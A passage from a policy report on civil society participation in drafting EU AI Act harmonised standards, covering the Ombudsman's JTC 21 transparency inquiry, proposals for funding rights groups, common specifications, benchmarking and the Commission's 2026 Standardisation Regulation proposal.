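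ETUC's newsletters do not attribute any change in a draft to a particular civil society group. The closest evidence of such influence is in the risk management draft, which explicitly covers the needs of vulnerable people. ANEC has campaigned on this, and in December 2025 it held a webinar on consumer vulnerability with Malcolm Fisk, one of its experts in JTC 21. But the Commission had asked for standards that reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the drafters might have included the passage without ANEC. The clearest examples of outsiders shaping a text still come from Koene's IEEE group, which was not writing standards for the AI Act.

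The Commission's influence is much easier to see. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also ruled that an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could not satisfy the Act's rules on quality management because it was based on a different idea of risk.

Commission staff, rather than outside HAS consultants, will assess the finished AI standards. This answers Galvagna's worry that private contractors might decide what level of risk to people's rights was acceptable. It does less to address her worry about expertise, since the Commission described its reviewers' knowledge as technical and procedural and did not mention human rights law.

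### The dispute over who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, criticised legislators in *Bias baked in* (2025) for leaving the details of the AI Act to standards organisations. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that a few large companies dominated the standards work and that Big Tech was overrepresented in JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and its working documents. It also wanted consultants to name their clients.

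The Commission replied by citing a survey that the Task Group Inclusiveness ran in spring 2025. According to the survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But 49 of the 195 eligible people did not reply, and ETUC cautions that the 146 replies may not be representative. If just over half of the respondents were from outside industry and all the non-respondents worked for companies, the non-industry share would fall to about 38%. "Independents" could also include consultants with corporate clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose those clients.

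Outsiders cannot count how many of the committee's experts work for companies, because its online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The Commission added that a central role for industry was reasonable, because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. That is a good reason to have companies on the committee, but it does little to show how many there should be when the subject is discrimination.

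Corporate Europe Observatory also proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would shut out every company that makes AI systems. This is a fair objection to copying all the rules, but publishing who employs each expert would exclude nobody. The Commission's only response on publishing employers was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

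The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how they produced it. The Commission then accepted that it had to monitor the work in detail. But it argued that the Court's ruling on public access covered only standards already cited in the Official Journal, and that it had to keep drafts and minutes confidential to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

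Anjinho was not satisfied on that point, and in April 2026 she wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what the Commission could legally require of the standards organisations.

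Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society participation. She still made suggestions on transparency and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards organisations more open. Her decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21. Her suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC, which hold the minutes and membership lists, are private bodies outside her jurisdiction.

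## The report's proposals and what has become of them

Galvagna made five proposals in her paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Three would bring more people who know about rights into JTC 21: new categories of funded organisation, wider grants for individual experts and a central hub. The other two, common specifications and a benchmarking institute, would have public bodies answer the questions that the committee avoids.

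### New categories of funded organisation

Galvagna suggested adding categories to Annex III of the 2012 Regulation for the rights and policy areas that the AI Act affects, such as privacy and surveillance, fair elections, and the right to education. An organisation in a new category would be eligible for EU funding and would have the same access to committees as ANEC or ETUC. It could hire someone to work on standards full-time, which would help with lack of time, the problem that groups at her workshop mentioned most often.

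The Regulation supports her argument, because it gives the "broad impact" of standards on society as the reason for strengthening these organisations' role. When lawmakers drew up the list, the New Legislative Framework mostly covered manufactured products, and the main risks were to health and safety. If the list stays the same, the EU will fund an environmental organisation to comment on standards for AI in schools, but no organisation to represent students.

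Parliament and the Council would have to make this change, since the Commission has no power to add a category. If the new categories kept the current rule on mandates, each organisation would need the backing of national non-profits in 18 member states. An education organisation could probably get it, since students and teachers have national unions in most of the EU. Groups working on surveillance or election integrity would find it much harder. Equinet would not qualify, because its members are public bodies. A single category for fundamental rights would be easier to fill than several narrow ones, because a privacy group in one country and an anti-discrimination group in another could both mandate the same organisation.

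It would also be cheaper. The four existing grants together average about €4.2 million a year. Three new organisations would add roughly €1.1 million if each received as much as ETUC, and €5 million if each received as much as SBS.

The strongest objection is that the money would pay for seats on a committee that does not want to decide which risks to people's rights are acceptable. Galvagna replies that civil society experts are useful even if they never interpret the law, and that a coalition might win arguments that a lone ANEC representative loses. Money may also not be enough. Saint-Aubin told her that even with a larger budget ETUC would be short of experts, because few trade unionists are willing and able to do the work, and untrained newcomers often get confused and give up.

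The Commission does not seem to have taken up the idea. Its October 2026 proposal for a new Regulation broadly keeps the current framework for including stakeholders, according to a statement by SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). But Parliament and the Council now have the whole Regulation to consider, so they could add a category without a separate reform.

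### Grants for individual experts

StandICT is a Commission-funded fellowship programme that pays experts for travel to standards meetings and for the time they spend preparing for and attending them. The call for applications that Galvagna examined welcomed expertise in privacy, data governance and justice, but did not mention fundamental rights in general. She wanted the Commission to encourage the programme to accept experts in more areas of rights. She also wanted the programme's website corrected, because it suggested that the money was only for international work, although fellows could also use it for work in CEN and CENELEC.

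An individual does not need mandates from 18 countries. A discrimination lawyer could use a grant to join a national mirror committee or delegation and work with the people who decide how the country votes.

However, a delegate has to present the country's position, even when it differs from their own. A fellow also has no members to consult, whereas ANEC's experts can ask national consumer groups. And a short grant is a poor match for work that takes years.

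The Commission could widen the grants without new legislation, but the best time to do so for the first AI Act standards has passed, because drafting was already well under way by early 2026. New fellows could contribute more to later revisions.

### A central hub

The hub would do for rights groups what ANEC and ETUC do for their national members. Its staff would explain why standards matter to a group's work, teach the procedures and help people without a technical background understand the drafts. At least one staff member would also follow the committee continuously and pass on the views of groups that can't attend.

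Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress already takes part in this way through ETUC. After she organised a training session with ETUC, several of her colleagues became interested enough to attend a workshop about the AI Standards Hub, a British project at the Alan Turing Institute. This is only modest evidence that training helps, because attending a workshop takes far less commitment than following a standard for five years.

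The difficulty is deciding whom the hub's representative would speak for. To test hiring software for racial bias, a developer may need data on applicants' ethnicity. An equality group might want the standard to require collecting that data, while a privacy group might want the standard to forbid it. ANEC's and ETUC's members also disagree among themselves, but ANEC's are at least all consumer groups and ETUC's all trade unions.

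Bringing people together also does not guarantee wider participation. In *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, praises the Commission's Multi-Stakeholder Platform on ICT Standardisation for including civil society alongside governments and standards organisations. But Galvagna found that the platform had very few civil society members and that most of them were Annex III organisations.

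CEN and CENELEC (2025) agree that they need more participation from civil society and name a lack of awareness and knowledge as one of the biggest barriers. Among other measures, CEN has joined Edu4standards, an EU-funded project to improve teaching about standards at universities. The project may eventually produce more experts, but it won't give existing charities more staff time.

JTC 21's Task Group Inclusiveness is the closest thing to a hub for AI, but it covers only one committee and relies on ETUC's small staff.

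### Common specifications

Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but the Commission adopts them itself, after a vote by representatives of the member states. Galvagna wanted it to use this power, or threaten to, if JTC 21's standards did too little to protect rights. It could then consult a wider range of civil society groups than CEN and CENELEC do, as well as organisations that involve the public in policymaking. It could also publish a draft on its "Have your say" website, where a union without time for committee meetings could comment once.

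Article 41 of the AI Act gives the Commission this power, but lawmakers changed the conditions between the 2021 proposal and the final text.

| | 2021 proposal | Act adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| When the Commission may act | standards are missing or insufficient, or there is a specific safety or rights concern | no standards organisation accepts the request, or the standards are late, do not comply with the request or do too little for fundamental rights |
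| Effect of a cited standard | does not prevent common specifications | prevents them for the same requirements, as does a citation expected within a reasonable period |
| Whom the Commission must consult | bodies and expert groups set up under sectoral EU law | an advisory forum that includes industry, small firms, academics and civil society |

The advisory forum improves on the 2021 text and is close to what Galvagna wanted. But the restriction on cited standards makes the power less useful for her purpose. Suppose the Commission cites JTC 21's standard on risk management and later concludes that companies need firmer limits on risks to privacy. The 2021 proposal would have let it add those limits itself, but under the final Act it would first have to withdraw the citation, at least in part, and companies would lose some of their legal certainty in the meantime. The Commission therefore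 has to judge whether a standard protects rights well enough before citing it.

Common specifications would move political choices from a private committee to public officials, but not to Parliament. Galvagna notes that the national representatives who vote on similar measures are usually not elected and tend to come from trade and economy ministries. They might know as little about discrimination law as the committee's engineers do. Still, voters can hold a government responsible for its vote more easily than they can a working group whose members they can't identify.

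Critics outside civil society worry more about two competing systems. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns of fragmentation if the EU extends common specifications to more laws before it has reformed the 2012 Regulation. The Commission proposed that extension in its Omnibus IV package. Its October 2026 proposal contains a different procedure, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation that promotes open technologies. The Commission describes common specifications as a targeted fallback, while SBS and its partners want them used strictly as a last resort.

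### A benchmarking institute

The idea of a benchmarking institute came from the European Parliament's industry committee. Its draft amendments would have had the European Artificial Intelligence Board, an advisory body under the AI Act, either design an independent institution or host a benchmarking authority itself. Galvagna hoped the benchmarking body would work out how to measure risks to fundamental rights and decide which levels were acceptable. Ansgar Koene, the JTC 21 participant from EY, also thought it could answer the more political questions that procedural standards leave open.

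Article 15(2) of the final Act kept only the part about measurement. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. It does not create an institute or make anyone responsible for setting thresholds.

For face recognition, a benchmark could specify a set of test photographs and require separate error rates for men and women or for people with different skin colours. Buyers could then compare two systems fairly, but they still wouldn't know whether either was accurate enough for a police search.

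David Filip's ISO group first defines a quality such as robustness and then works out how to measure it. He argues that it makes sense for a law to require a particular level only after both steps are done, which suggests that an institute would have struggled to say what level to require. Risks to rights are even harder to measure, because one design choice can protect privacy and make discrimination more difficult to detect, so no single number captures both effects.

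These are good reasons not to expect one threshold for all high-risk AI, but weaker reasons against setting limits for one narrow use at a time. For face recognition, an institute could measure how well existing systems perform and estimate the harm from different error rates, and elected politicians could then choose the limit. The Act provides for the measurements but not for politicians to choose the limit.

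### The Commission's 2026 proposal

The Commission published its proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation on 6 October 2026. It would apply to all European standards and has a much broader purpose than Galvagna's report. In March, Guillaume Roty, head of the Commission's standards policy unit, called the revision a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the EU's economic strategy, according to *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), the European Economic and Social Committee's summary of its hearing. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal and may change it.

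According to EUbusiness, the proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards organisations to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. Including the national organisations matters because they hold the votes. The existing duty has not given ANEC or ETUC enough staff to follow the work, so a stronger duty will help only if somebody enforces it or pays for the experts.

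A more concrete change would, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, require standards organisations to publish a list of all the stakeholders who took part in developing each standard. This duty would be binding, unlike the request in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The list would finally let outsiders count how many of JTC 21's members work for large technology companies, but only if it names each expert's employer and not just the national body that sent them.

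The Commission also wants to send some requests to standards organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, for urgent or highly specialised work. Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, welcomed the proposal and expects open-source communities to benefit. Many important software standards already come from organisations that the EU does not formally recognise. Before the proposal came out, Orgalim, which represents manufacturers, had argued that the number of European standards organisations should not change, because more of them would dilute industry's input.

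ETUC has even more reason than a large industry association to fear spreading itself too thin. The four funded organisations may have to apply for access to these other bodies, as they already do in ISO and the IEC, unless the new Regulation makes that access automatic.

Small firms have mixed feelings about the proposal. SMEunited's president, Davide Galli, said that citing technical specifications from outside the usual process could give small companies a presumption of conformity sooner. A consumer group might see this as a disadvantage, because it would have little chance to change a specification that others had already finished.

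SBS and its partners are more worried about their own role. They say the proposal seems to confine organisations like SBS to "standardisation activities in support of Union legislation", in particular the standards the Commission requests. This would make little difference for AI, since the Commission requested the main standards. But if the same limit applied to ANEC and ECOS, it could be harder to fund some of their other work, such as ANEC's campaign for reflectors on ordinary pushchairs.

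They also fear that the proposal's free access to standards will take away money that now pays for small-business experts. In their joint paper of 3 December 2026, SBS and its partners welcomed the Commission's objectives and called for stronger representation of small firms.

### Whether faster drafting would help

The Commission expects its measures to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, which could save small organisations work. At Saint-Aubin's rate of two to ten hours a month, following one standard takes 144 to 720 hours over six years and 96 to 480 hours over four.

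That assumes the monthly workload stays the same. If the committee has the same number of meetings and comments to get through in less time, the total hours stay the same and the monthly load rises by half, to between 3 and 15 hours per standard. An expert who follows four standards would then need 12 to 60 hours a month instead of 8 to 40. A company can assign a second engineer, but a union with only one AI expert would have to drop a standard.

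The effect therefore depends on where in the process the two years are saved. DIGITALEUROPE blames the system's problems mainly on how the EU has implemented the Regulation and points to delays in citing finished standards. If the Commission saved time there, civil society would lose nothing, because the drafting would already be over. But several of the Commission's measures, such as clearer deadlines and the use of specifications from elsewhere, would shorten or replace the drafting. Without more funding, these measures will probably reduce the influence of organisations with few staff.

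### Whether standards should define rights at all

BEUC, which represents consumer organisations in EU policymaking generally, wants to keep some questions away from standards committees. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) recommends that the EU list the areas where it may not use standards to support its laws, including the definition of ethical values and of fundamental rights. It also recommends that product laws be detailed enough to leave standards organisations little room for interpretation. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, would check that each new proposal for such a law does not delegate lawmaking.

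The European Economic and Social Committee takes a similar view of employment in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*. It says that standards must not regulate workers' rights, working conditions or collective bargaining, but also calls for funding to help trade unions and civil society take part. Saint-Aubin is cautious because unions in different countries want different things, and a uniform standard could leave some workers worse off than their national rules do. He would prefer standards to encourage negotiation between employers and unions.

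BEUC's approach gives lawmakers the responsibility, as Galvagna's interviewees said it should. But Parliament and the Council chose the phrase "appropriate level of accuracy" in the AI Act, and a check on future proposals would not make it clearer. They may have left such terms vague because they could not agree on more precise ones. In that case, a ban on defining them in standards would leave each company to decide what they mean, at least until a court ruled.

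The committees would still need civil society under a ban on defining rights, because even a standard on record-keeping can affect people's rights.

Chiara Giovannini of ANEC argued that policymakers should either fund civil society well enough to represent the public interest in standards or stop using standards to carry out public policy. The AI Act already relies on standards for this purpose, and the Commission's 2026 proposal would continue that approach across EU product law. By Giovannini's reasoning, the EU must therefore fund civil society's participation adequately.
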